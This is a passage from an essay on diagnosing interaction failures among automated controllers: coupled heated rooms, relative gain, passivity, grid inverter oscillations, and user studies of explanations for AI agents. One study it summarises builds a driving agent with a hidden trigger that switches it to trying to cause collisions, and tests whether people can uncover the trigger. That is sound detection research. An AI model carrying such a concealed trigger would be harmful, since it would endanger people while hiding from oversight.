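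The operator can also freeze controller 2, by holding heater 2 at its present output, and watch controller 1. Room 1 then has the characteristic equation *s*² + *s* + 1 = 0 and settles at its target. If the fault were inside controller 1, room 1 would keep drifting. Room 2 will probably not return to its target during the test, because nothing is controlling it.

Diagnosing the failure requires the explanations of the controllers' rules as well as the cross-gain, as the guarded claim predicts. A cross-gain of 1.2 is harmless when both controllers are off. It is also harmless if heater 2 is controlled using room 1's thermometer and heater 1 using room 2's, because each controller then runs the heater with the stronger effect on the room it measures, and the temperature difference between the rooms dies away.

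### Relative gain as a warning

Engineers use a standard ratio, which Bristol introduced in 1966, to turn the cross-gain into a warning. *Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) defines the numerator as the effect of an input on its own output when the other controllers are off, and the denominator as the same effect when the other controllers hold their outputs exactly on target.

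In the failing case, one extra unit from heater 2 warms room 2 by one degree when controller 1 is off. When controller 1 is on, the extra unit would also warm room 1 by 1.2 degrees, so controller 1 cuts heater 1 by 1.2 units. That cut cools room 2 by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 degrees, so room 2 finishes 0.44 degrees colder than it started. The relative gain is 1/(−0.44), or −2.27. In general, for this plant it is

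1/(1 − *a*²),

which gives 1.33 when *a* is 0.5. A value of 1.33 means that the other controller cancels a quarter of the heater's effect. A negative value means that the other controller reverses the effect, so controller 2 is adding heat in order to warm the room and is cooling it.

Grosdidier's doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control* (1986), showed that when controllers have integral action, a negative value for one of them means at least one of three things: the whole system is unstable, that controller is unstable when it runs alone, or the remaining controllers are unstable without it. Each room controller is stable alone, so the whole system must be unstable. Grosdidier also proved that retuning cannot stabilize such a pair. If both controllers' gain *k* is lowered from 1 to 0.1, the difference between the rooms still grows, but it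 takes about eight and a half hours instead of one to grow by a factor of *e*.

These tests need only the steady effects of each input, which are often the only data available for a chemical plant. Morari (1985), in *Robust stability of systems with integral control*, likewise used only steady effects to derive conditions under which a stabilising integral controller exists. The usual advice is to pair each input with an output so that the relative gain is close to 1 and never negative.

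The advice to avoid negative values matters for operators too, because a negative value can make it dangerous to freeze a controller. For example, suppose *a* stays at 1.2 and controller 1 is unchanged, but controller 2 follows the rule d*u*₂/d*t* = +0.2*y*₂, which turns its heater down when room 2 is too cold. Both rooms settle despite this apparently mistaken rule, because controller 1 reverses heater 2's effect on room 2. If the operator freezes controller 1, the reversal stops. Room 2's characteristic equation is then *s*² + *s* − 0.2 = 0, and its temperature runs away as fast as in the original failure.

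A controller trained by trial and error alongside controller 1 could plausibly learn such a rule. A faithful explanation of the rule would look like evidence of a fault, and an operator who "corrected" the rule would create the failure. Skogestad and Postlethwaite warn that engineers can produce similar arrangements by tuning one controller at a time. The system then depends on every controller staying in service, and a heater at its limit is in effect out of service.

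Relative gain also misses some interactions. Suppose that heater 2 warms room 1 by two degrees per unit but heater 1 has no effect on room 2. Both relative gains are 1, although room 1's temperature changes whenever heater 2's output does. Interaction in one direction cannot create a loop, so it cannot destabilise two controllers that are stable alone. The lecture notes *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice* (Johansson, 2013) state more generally that the whole system is stable if each loop is stable alone and the relative gains show no two-way interaction at any frequency. But the relative gains would not help an operator work out why room 1 keeps warming up.

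The phrase "at any frequency" matters because relative gain depends on how fast things are changing. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the example of a pressurised vessel, like those that separate oil from gas offshore, with one valve for liquid and one for vapour. The relative gain for the obvious pairing is 1 for very slow and very fast changes, so a steady-state check would show no problem. For swings that take about ten minutes, it is about 0.25, and the opposite pairing is probably better.

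The warning is also less reliable with three or more controllers. Niederlinski's steady-state test for systems that are unstable at all gains is exact for two controllers, but larger systems can pass it and still be unstable. Grosdidier corrected Niederlinski's claim that the test identifies every such system. A system whose relative gains are all positive can also have the same problems as one with a negative value. Some three-input plants have no pairing that avoids negative values.

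### When explanations do find the fault

In a different failure of the same two rooms, per-controller explanations would be very useful. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 again and that two learned controllers have replaced the originals. Each reads its own room's thermometer and a shared outdoor thermometer, so that it can add heat before the rooms get cold. An engineer who examined them would find that both had learned approximately this rule:

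*u* = −2 × (degrees above target) + 0.4 × (10 − outdoor temperature)

The outdoor thermometer then sticks at −10°C on a day when the real temperature is 10°C, so both controllers turn up their heaters. Controllers with this rule do not accumulate errors, so the rooms settle three degrees too warm.

The operator opens the explanation of controller 1. It attributes −6 to the room's own temperature and +8 to the outdoor thermometer, which leaves two extra units of heat. Controller 2's attribution is the same. The outdoor thermometer is the only input raising the heat in both, so the operator compares its reading with a weather report and finds the fault in a minute or two.

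Explanations work here because the cause is an input, and both controllers' explanations list their inputs. In the earlier failure, the cause was in the ducts, which neither controller reads. The shared-sensor method would also work well for larger systems. With 50 controllers, an operator or a simple program could count how often each sensor appears near the top of the 50 lists, without examining any of the 1,225 pairs of controllers.

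But the attributions would be the same on a day when it really was −10°C, so an operator would need the weather report to tell the two days apart. The pattern is also harder to see if the faulty sensor measures the quantity the controller is trying to keep on target. Grosdidier points out that a controller with integral action will then keep acting to remove a nonexistent error, possibly until the system becomes unstable. Its explanation would look normal because the controller always acts to correct errors.

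### Facts about single parts that guarantee the whole

An engineer can use some facts about a single part to predict how it will behave when connected to other parts. Two theorems are especially useful for this, and both concern terminal behaviour, which is how a part responds at its connections, whatever is inside it.

George Zames proved the small-gain theorem in 1966. It applies to two parts connected in a loop, so that each one's output is the other's input. A part's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If both parts are stable alone and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable, because every disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

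For the original pair of rooms, the first part is room 1 with its heater and controller. Its input is the heat from heater 2, and its output is heater 1's response. If heater 2 swings up and down by one unit, heater 1 responds by at most about 1.15*a* units, which happens when the swings last about an hour and a half. The second part is room 2 with its own equipment, and it has the same gain. The product of the two gains is less than 1 if *a* is below about 0.87, so the theorem guarantees stability at *a* = 0.5 but not at 1.2. The rooms are stable up to *a* = 1, but the theorem can't guarantee this between 0.87 and 1 because it assumes that the disturbances always reinforce one another as much as possible.

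The passivity theorem uses energy instead of size. A part is passive if it never gives out more energy through its connections than it has taken in and stored. If passive parts are joined so that whatever energy one gives out another takes in, the combination is also passive, so it generates no energy that could drive an oscillation. If the parts also lose some energy whenever they move, disturbances die away.

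In the two-room example, the product of heater output and temperature plays the role of energy. An integral controller is passive for any positive *k*. If *u*₁ is held at 1 and *u*₂ at −1, the temperatures settle at 1 − *a* and *a* − 1, and the products add up to 2(1 − *a*). At *a* = 0.5 the sum is 1 and the rooms absorb "energy", but at *a* = 1.2 it is −0.4 and they supply it. The rooms stop being passive at exactly the value of *a* where the system becomes unstable, so the theorem gives no false alarms for this plant.

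These theorems weaken the sceptical argument. If every device in a large system passes a passivity test and the network between them is also passive, engineers do not have to check each pair of devices, so 50 devices need only 50 tests. But the tests do not explain why a device acts as it does, and a controller could pass or fail whether or not engineers can understand its internal rules.

### Finding an oscillation among inverters with secret software

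At present, these ideas are used most in power grids. Solar farms, batteries and most new wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. An inverter's behaviour depends largely on its control software, whereas an ordinary generator's depends largely on the physics of its heavy rotor. Manufacturers keep the inverter software secret, so grid operators have to diagnose interactions among controllers without an explanation of how each one works. Oscillations like those in the Spanish grid before the April 2025 blackout have made this problem urgent.

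The usual solution is to measure each inverter's impedance, which is the ratio of voltage to current at its terminals. Engineers add a small ripple to the voltage, record the resulting ripple in the current, and repeat this over a range of frequencies. Grid power has three phases, which engineers describe with two voltages and two currents, so the impedance at each frequency is a table of four numbers. Engineers normally need two different ripples to get the four equations that determine these numbers. *Identification of dq-Asymmetric Impedances as Complex Transfer Functions* (2026) proposes a way to find the whole table from a single ripple. According to its introduction, such measurements require neither protected information nor knowledge of which devices are behind the connection. This makes them useful for data centres, whose effect on the grid is still poorly characterised.

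If *Z* is the impedance of one inverter and *Z*g is the impedance of the rest of the grid as seen from the same point, an oscillation can sustain itself without any outside push when

*Z*(λ) + *Z*g(λ) = 0.

The number λ has the same role as *s* had for the two rooms. Its real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and its imaginary part gives the frequency. λ depends on both the inverter and the grid.

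An inverter is passive if the resistive part of its impedance is not negative at any frequency. Cecati, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stability Analysis in IBR-Dominated Grids* that grid codes, the rules that equipment must meet before it can connect, increasingly include passivity criteria. The main weakness of these criteria is at low frequencies, where the slow control loops that keep an inverter in step with the grid can make it non-passive. The criteria are also conservative, because many inverters that fail them would cause no trouble. Researchers have tried to reduce both problems by combining conditions on gain with conditions on phase, or by applying different conditions in different frequency ranges.

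A failed passivity test therefore gives an operator a list of possible causes but doesn't identify the actual one. During an oscillation, the operator needs to know which devices are driving it. To find them, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2021) developed a "grey-box" method in *Participation Analysis in Impedance Models*, which calculates how far λ would move if one device changed slightly.

In the two-room example, the growth rate is 0.17 when the cross-gain *a* is 1.2. Raising *a* by 0.01 adds about 0.0075 to the growth rate, while raising the gain of either controller by 0.01 adds about 0.00075. The controllers get equal scores, which is fair because they are equally involved, and the cross-gain gets a score ten times as high.

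For a device in a grid, the calculation starts from the current that would flow if someone inserted a small extra voltage beside it. The ratio of that current to the voltage is

*Y*(*s*) = 1/(*Z*(*s*) + *Z*g(*s*)).

This ratio becomes infinite at *s* = λ. How steeply it rises as *s* approaches λ depends on a number *R*, called the residue, which measures how strongly the oscillation shows up at that device. Zhu, Gu and colleagues proved that a small change Δ*Z* in the device's impedance moves λ by

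Δλ = −*R* × Δ*Z*(λ).

When four-number tables replace the single numbers, the right-hand side becomes a sum of such products. The operator can calculate all of this from measured impedances and a model of the lines connecting the devices.

With only the impedances and the network model, the method ranks the devices by the largest effect each could have on the oscillation. The same data also show whether making a device larger, for example by connecting more turbines at a wind farm, would weaken or strengthen the oscillation. To find out which setting inside the device to change, the operator also needs the manufacturer to disclose how much the impedance changes when each setting changes. This information reveals little about the software.

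Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with 68 connection points, to which they added six wind farms and one large inverter. They deliberately mistuned the inverter and two of the wind farms, and one ordinary generator was already poorly damped. The simulation had three weakly damped oscillations. The method traced the one at 5.6 cycles a second mainly to the poorly damped generator, and the one at 13.1 to the inverter. The one at 19.4 involved both mistuned wind farms and another generator. Enlarging that generator would have reduced this oscillation, whereas enlarging the wind farms would have made it worse.

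In the last step, Zhu, Gu and colleagues found that the trouble at the wind farms came from two control loops inside each inverter, one that regulates current and one that tracks the grid's rhythm. The loops interacted badly because the grid was relatively weak there. When the researchers changed the settings as the method recommended, all three oscillations died away faster. When they changed one setting of the large inverter by 50% in the wrong direction, an oscillation grew and spread through the whole system.

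The test conditions were favourable, since the researchers had planted most of the faults, they calculated the impedances from full models instead of measuring them in the field, and no human operator took part. Even so, the method located an interaction that no one could have found by examining each device alone. The final step resembles a per-controller explanation because it relates one device's settings to its behaviour, but it was useful because the network calculation had already identified which device and frequency to examine.

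### Large disturbances, changing conditions and learned controllers

A device's impedance describes how it responds to small ripples around one operating point, meaning one combination of power and voltage. Cecati and colleagues show that an inverter's impedance can change considerably between operating points, especially at low frequencies. A measurement taken on a quiet morning may therefore be wrong by the evening peak. The operator's own remedies can also move the operating point. For example, adjusting inverters to hold the voltage steady over the long term changes how well they damp oscillations.

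Large disturbances trigger effects that small ones do not, such as an inverter reaching its current limit. Cecati and colleagues simulated an inverter with the same control rule during the same brief voltage drop on three grids of different strength. It recovered on the medium grid. On the weak grid, it lost synchronization with the grid because it had no steady state to settle into. On the strong grid, it reached its current limit during the drop and became unstable after the voltage returned, because the controller had kept accumulating errors it could not correct.

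In another of their simulations, the voltage suddenly shifted in phase. An inverter that adjusted its rhythm very quickly began to oscillate, as a small-ripple analysis had predicted. An inverter that adjusted slowly looked well damped in the same analysis, but it hit its current limit and failed.

Discrete rules are another difficulty. Zhu, Gu and colleagues note that their method can follow a large change in a continuous setting by taking many small steps, but cannot follow a change in a logical setting this way. The rule in Leveson's English reactor to freeze all the controls on any fault was a discrete rule. It had no effect on the plant's response until a fault triggered it, so measurements during normal running would not have revealed it. For large disturbances, Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend adding detailed simulation, which shows whether the system fails but gives little insight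 into why.

The model of the network can also be too simple. Jane-Soneira and Stanojev (2026), in *Limitations of RMS-based Stability Assessment of Converter-based Grids*, studied an industrial grid that standard commercial analysis had classed as stable, but a detailed simulation showed growing oscillations. The standard analysis treats the network as if it responded instantly, so it leaves out the network's fast electrical behaviour. An impedance-based model that included this behaviour correctly identified the unstable oscillations.

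Much recent work aims to extend impedance methods to changing conditions. One approach is to train a neural network to predict an inverter's impedance from its power, voltage and frequency, so that engineers need not repeat the measurements at every operating point. Another is to compress many measured impedances into a few underlying features and use them to predict the impedance at unstable operating points, where engineers cannot measure it directly because the system will not stay there. Cecati and colleagues consider such methods fairly mature for small disturbances. But the networks may be unreliable in conditions they were not trained on, and most do not indicate when a prediction is poor.

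Other methods estimate an oscillation's frequency and damping directly from voltage and current measurements as they arrive. These could help with detection because they can show that an oscillation is losing damping before it becomes obvious.

Learned controllers are a harder problem than learned models of ordinary controllers. The small-gain and passivity theorems apply to them in principle, since both have versions for non-linear systems. But to use either theorem, someone has to show that the controller meets its condition for every signal it could receive, and tests cover only the signals that the engineers tried. Retraining may also change whether the controller meets the condition. Cecati and colleagues list grids with many separate data-driven controllers among the open problems, and report that researchers understand little about how such controllers interact and have few guarantees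 of stability. They add that data from a single inverter will not fill this gap, because connected inverters produce behaviour that never appears when one runs alone.

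## Experiments that explain one AI agent to people

The calculations for the two rooms assume an operator who reads every explanation correctly and draws every available conclusion from it. Several research groups have run experiments to test what people do with explanations. In most of these experiments, the explanations are about an AI agent, a program that chooses one action after another, usually by rules learned through trial and error. A learned controller is one kind of agent, but most of the agents in the experiments played simple games.

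In these experiments, some people had to predict what the agent would do next, some had to find out why it had failed, and some had to work out what would have prevented the failure. An explanation that helps with one task may not help with another.

### Predicting the agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation, separately and together, on 124 people at Oregon State University. None was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched a trained agent play a strategy game in which a tank had to attack an object in one of the four quarters of a map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

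At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which target the agent would choose and then saw its choice. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the reward decomposition for each possible target, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, participants described how they thought the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the people who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. If the explanations had no effect, a difference that large would arise in about one experiment in 200. As a group, the people who had seen reward bars also scored significantly higher than those who had not. But that group includes the people who saw both explanations, so this result does not show that reward bars are enough on their own.

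People learned different things from reward bars and saliency maps. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent's forecasts. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked at random to explore, as learning agents do, and had hit some of its allies. Its forecasts still included the penalties for such accidents after the random attacks had stopped, so it predicted heavy penalties even when it was attacking enemies. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen reward bars, but most of the people who saw the bars missed it. The fault would have been hard to find by watching the game, because the agent seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other option.

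Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this by applying that simple rule, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen.

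Anderson and colleagues also measured how much extra time people spent when they had saliency maps, reward bars or both. At every decision, people with both spent more extra time than the other two groups' extra times added together. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Both explanations concerned the same agent, so combining the explanations of 50 different controllers could take much longer than reading them one by one.

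A 2023 experiment with the arcade game Pac-Man suggests that people can understand an agent better without making better decisions about it. The researchers trained three agents with different goals and showed people typical moments from each one's play. Some people also saw counterfactual images, slightly altered screens meant to make the agent choose a different move. People then had to name the object that mattered most to each agent. The average score out of three was 0.8 without counterfactual images and 1.65 with the better of two methods for making them, even though only about half of those images would have changed the agent's move. But people who saw the images were no better at choosing which agent should play for them when the aim was a high score or a long game.

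### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, set a task much closer to diagnosis. They trained agents to make coffee in a simulated world with unusual recipes, some of which used lava. Each agent trained on a single layout so that it would cope badly with changes. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded the agent going wrong.

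Seventy people recruited online watched four of these recordings and had to say what had changed. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw four snapshots from each recording. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of surroundings in which the agent would have taken the right action.

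The pictures came from the agent's world model, a network that predicts what the surroundings will look like after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network to work backwards from the situation that the right action would have led to and generate the situation that should have come before it. A participant can then look for the difference between this picture and the real snapshot.

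People with the pictures identified the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for people without them. The difference was large in every scenario. When the researchers had moved an essential object, the figures were 86% and 33%. In the hardest scenario, where they had removed an object that the recipe did not need, the figures were 27% and 3%. People with the pictures took about as long as people without them and reported less mental effort.

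People therefore benefited from seeing where the agent's model of its surroundings was wrong, the kind of error that Leveson links to system accidents. However, the cause in this experiment was always a visible difference between the expected surroundings and the real ones. The method also requires the right action as an input before it can generate a picture, and the researchers supplied that action. An operator in the data hall would have to decide which of the scheduler's moves was wrong, even though each one sent jobs to the cooler aisle as intended. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to correct an agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not test this.

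An alternative is to let people ask their own questions. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a tool that searches recordings of an agent for situations the user describes. In the paper's driving simulation, a user could ask for clips in which the agent's car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The user chooses these conditions from menus, and the program translates them into a logical formula and finds the clips that satisfy it.

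To test the tool, Amitai and colleagues made faulty agents by joining two agents. One drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane and next to another car. The other then took over and, in one version, tried to hit other cars. Thirteen people who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning had to find the trigger. Eight used the query tool, and five watched a fixed series of up to 40 clips that an algorithm had selected as important and varied.

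When participants had a list of four possible triggers, all eight people with the query tool found the right one, and six of them recognised it as soon as they searched for it. In a harder task without a list, participants saw two clips of the fault, learned that the agent was trying to cause collisions, and had to suggest a trigger and check it. Five of the eight people with the query tool found the exact trigger, and four of them confirmed it and gave it as their answer. The five people with fixed clips could not call up the situation they wanted to check, and three of them gave up a correct answer for a vaguer one.

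Thirteen people are too few for a firm comparison, and one of the researchers sat with them during the sessions. But unlike most explanations, the query tool lets a person test a hypothesis, much as the operator of the two rooms could by freezing one controller. It can also search for situations involving other cars, as well as the agent's own actions. Its main limit is that an expert has to choose the conditions in the menus in advance, so the menus would probably have no entry for an interaction that nobody had planned.

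### Working out how to prevent a crash

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) used a similar driving simulation to test whether counterfactual explanations help people find and repair a failure. After a crash, the program searches for a slightly different series of actions that would have avoided it, such as slowing down a few moments earlier. It tries many alternatives in simulation and favours those that change few actions, change them late, and still work if the surrounding traffic behaves differently. It found at least one alternative for 89% of 247 crashes.

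Sixty people recruited online each studied ten crashes with explanations. One group saw the program's alternative actions. The other group saw only which earlier action the agent should have changed. Both groups then looked at nine new crashes without explanations and had to pick out the action to change and choose a better one.

The two groups did almost equally well. People who had seen the alternatives identified the right action in 42.6% of cases, compared with 42.2% in the other group. They found a correct repair in 17.0% of cases, compared with 18.5%. Yet the people who had seen the alternatives were significantly more confident that they understood the agent, and they rated their explanations as more useful and detailed. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. It would be dangerous in a control room, where a confident operator may stop looking for other causes.

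The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind helped. It also tested what people had learned from earlier crashes, whereas people in the coffee experiment had an explanation of the failure they were diagnosing. This may be why the results look so different. An operator would normally have an explanation of the current failure too, so the coffee experiment is more realistic in this respect.

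The driving simulation contains other cars, so it resembles an interaction failure more than the coffee kitchen does. But the program treats the other cars' behaviour as outside the agent's control, so when it checks whether an alternative would have prevented a crash, it replays the episode with the other traffic behaving as before. This would be a mistake in the data hall, where the fans would have responded to any change in the scheduler's decisions.

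### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from people doing work they already knew. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland and another with 113 radiologists in the United States. The AI models in these experiments assessed images and did not control anything.

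Each factory worker inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects, with a picture of a faultless board beside each one for comparison. A model scored every board's quality from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 indicated a likely defect. One group of workers saw only the score. The other group also saw a heatmap, a type of saliency map that highlighted where the model had detected something unusual on the board.

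Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, and workers with only the score found 82%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on defective and faultless boards, was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. Both groups took about five seconds per board. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone.

The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained them. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the groups with and without heatmaps found the same share of the lesions, 90.4%. The whole gain therefore came from X-rays without lesions. The averages imply that the group with heatmaps correctly cleared about 77% of these, compared with about 68% for the group without.

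Explanations are especially valuable if they help people notice when a model is wrong, but the two experiments had different results on this. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the model's mistakes, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8%, compared with 57.7% for those without them. Both comparisons depend on very few pictures. The models' accuracy figures imply that one was wrong about five of the 200 boards and the other about five of the 50 X-rays. The difference in the factory was statistically significant, but it might not hold for a different five mistakes. The evidence that heatmaps helped people accept correct predictions is much stronger and is consistent across both experiments.

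Heatmaps suited this work well because each decision involved one model and one picture, and the cause of a low score, such as a missing component, was visible in the picture. The heatmap showed workers where to look, and they could compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board without knowing how the model worked. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience with it. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers. This suggests that most of the benefit came from showing people where to look.

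The stuck outdoor thermometer in the two-room example is a similar problem, because the operator can check the sensor that the explanations point to. In the duct failure, a heatmap over the control panel would highlight a correct reading, and checking it would not help the operator find the cause.

### Control-room operators in mining and paper-making

Process plant operators have more experience with connected equipment than students or radiologists do. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*) tested a dashboard with 14 operators, eight in copper mining and six in paper pulp production. They held the sessions at the operators' workplaces but, for safety, outside the control room. In these plants, a small adjustment can have large effects that take time to appear.

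The dashboard showed a model's forecast of copper concentration at the mine and of Kappa, a measure of pulp quality, at the mill. It explained the forecast with feature importance, a form of feature attribution that gives each sensor a score. Operators could also open charts of the sensors' past readings and see which moments had most affected the forecast.

To test whether the operators understood the model, the researchers hid a new forecast and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only four of the 13 operators whose results they report relied on the explanations. The rest looked at the sensors they normally use and worked out where the process was heading. Brorsson and colleagues say the likely reasons are that some operators did not understand the explanations and that the exercise resembled their everyday work. The exercise may therefore often have tested how well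 operators could predict the plant rather than the model.

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed the interviews from the same sessions and concluded that feature importance alone was not enough. It helped operators decide which sensors to look at first, but those who knew less about AI often took a sensor's high score to mean that the quantity it measured would cause the predicted change. They were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, although a quantity's recent values often predict its next one well.

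Most operators also thought that the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results. A few believed that it could act on the process directly, for example by changing the chemicals added at the mine. The model could only make forecasts. The confusion was understandable, since their plants already had automatic valves and programs that set chemical doses. When diagnosing a problem, an operator who believes that a forecasting program is acting on the plant may blame it for changes it could not have made.

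The operators normally investigated a problem by plotting several variables on one chart and looking for patterns that suggested a cause. The dashboard made this difficult because they often had to find one sensor, remember its value and then scroll to another. All eight operators from the mine struggled to find the information they needed to predict the forecast, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally relied on.

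These findings fit the claim that operators need information about the plant as well as explanations. They are not a direct test of it, because the researchers did not compare operators with and without explanations or measure how accurately operators diagnosed faults. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, went on to compare feature importance with counterfactual explanations in the pulp and paper industry. Neither kind of explanation describes how several controllers affect one another.

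### Testing people on an interaction failure

These experiments can show whether an explanation improves someone's understanding of one model or agent, and sometimes whether it helps them find a fault, though most of the experiments on agents used novices, simple games and failures with a single cause. None of the experiments gave people explanations of several interacting agents or asked anyone to diagnose an interaction failure, so they don't show whether a trained operator could use several explanations to find a feedback loop.

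The two heated rooms would make a suitable test. Researchers could divide operators into four groups, as Anderson and colleagues did. The first would get explanations of both controllers, the second a chart of both temperatures and the measured cross-gains, the third all of this, and the fourth only the ordinary alarms and separate readings. Some of the failures should come from the ducts and others from a stuck thermometer or a badly tuned controller, so that participants don't learn to blame the ducts every time.

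If the hopeful claim is right, explanations alone would help people diagnose the duct failures. If the guarded claim is right, explanations would help only alongside the chart and the cross-gains, and if the sceptical claim is right, they would not help. Given what Gajcin and Dusparic found, the researchers should also record how confident people are in wrong answers. They would then need to repeat the test with more controllers, because people who can combine two explanations may not be able to combine 50.

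## Control-room experiments on displays and decision support

The experiment proposed for the two heated rooms would give some operators relational information, or information about how parts of a plant affect one another. Most control rooms provide little of it, since they show each sensor's reading separately and sound an alarm whenever a reading leaves its normal range. In July 1994, the two operators on duty at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before an explosion. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues recount in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* that the UK's Health and Safety Executive listed poor displays and poor prioritisation of alarms among the main contributing factors.

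Researchers have tried to help operators by redesigning displays, warning of alarms earlier, and adding programs that diagnose faults and recommend actions.

### Ecological interface design

The best-known method for designing relational displays is ecological interface design. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out the theory in *Ecological Interface Design*, starting from the observation that people cannot directly see the properties that matter most in a complex plant, such as whether it is losing water. With the usual display, which Vicente and Rasmussen call "single-sensor-single-indicator", operators have to work out these properties themselves.

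The skills, rules, knowledge framework distinguishes three ways people control a system: practised skills for routine adjustments, rules for familiar problems, and reasoning from knowledge of the system for unfamiliar ones. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, argue that a display should support all three without forcing people to reason harder than the task requires. Operators usually have to reason through an interaction failure because nobody has written a rule for it.

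To support reasoning, the display shows the plant at several levels of Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy. For a tank that supplies hot water, the top level is the tank's purpose, to deliver water at a certain rate and temperature. Below it are the flows of mass and energy that make this possible, then general processes such as pumping and heating, then the individual pumps, valves and heaters with their settings, and finally their location and appearance. Operators can move down the hierarchy to see how the plant achieves something, or up to see why a part is there. An explanation of a controller would tell the operator why it opened a valve, whereas the hierarchy connects the valve to the water balance it affects.

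Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant with two reservoirs of heated water. They compared a display of the physical components with one that added functional relations, such as mass and energy balances. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* describes an experiment on how well such a display helps people deal with unanticipated events. Its literature review found no earlier experiment comparing a display based on the hierarchy with any other type.

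Practice could change the value of a display, since people may eventually learn the relations for themselves. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* therefore followed people for six months as they used a later version, DURESS II. It compared an ecological display with a more traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Participants started the plant up, tuned it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. The non-routine faults matter most here, because people can learn to recognise a routine fault without understanding how the plant works.

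### What a balance can reveal

A display of balances can help operators only if the balances contain the information they need, and a short calculation can check this. Suppose that, according to its flow meters, a reservoir receives 10 litres of water a second and supplies 8. If *V* is the volume of water in it,

d*V*/d*t* = inflow − outflow,

so the volume should grow by 2 litres a second. The level gauge shows it growing by only 0.5. All three readings may be within their normal ranges, so no alarm sounds, but 1.5 litres a second are missing. Either the reservoir is leaking or an instrument is wrong.

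The energy balance narrows down the possible faults. Suppose the water enters at 10°C and the heater supplies 840 kilowatts. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes 4.2 kilojoules, so at the metered inflow of 10 litres a second the temperature should rise by 840/(4.2 × 10) = 20 degrees, and the reservoir should settle at 30°C. If the inflow meter were wrong and only 8.5 litres a second were entering, the reservoir would settle at about 33.5°C. A leak would leave the temperature at 30°C, because the escaping water is as warm as the rest. A steady 30°C therefore rules out a fault in the inflow meter, but it does not distinguish a leak from a fault in the outflow meter or the level gauge, so someone still has to inspect the equipment.

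One objection to relational displays is that designers can include only the relations they know about, whereas the interactions that worried Perrow run through paths nobody planned. Defenders can reply that conservation laws hold whatever has gone wrong. The designer of the reservoir's display did not have to foresee a leak, because any unplanned loss of water upsets the mass balance.

This reply works surprisingly well for the two heated rooms. Suppose the designer of their display has never heard of the ducts between them. For room 1, the display compares the actual rate of temperature change with the rate expected from the room's heat loss and its own heater, which is −*y*₁ + *u*₁. The difference is

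d*y*₁/d*t* − (−*y*₁ + *u*₁) = *a* *u*₂.

When *a* is 1.2, room 1 gains 1.2 units of unexplained heat for every extra unit from heater 2. An operator who plotted the unexplained heat against heater 2's output would discover the path through the ducts and measure the cross-gain without switching either controller to manual.

During the failure, however, the two heaters move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so *u*₂ = −*u*₁. The unexplained heat therefore also equals −1.2*u*₁, as if heater 1 were cooling its own room. To rule this out, the operator needs a record of a time when both heaters moved in the same direction, for example after someone raised both target temperatures. Room 1 would then have gained unexplained heat as heater 1 went up, which a reversed heater could not cause.

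A balance also depends on good measurements of what is stored. At Three Mile Island, a mass balance that used the misleading pressurizer gauge could have shown that the readings disagreed, but not how much water covered the core.

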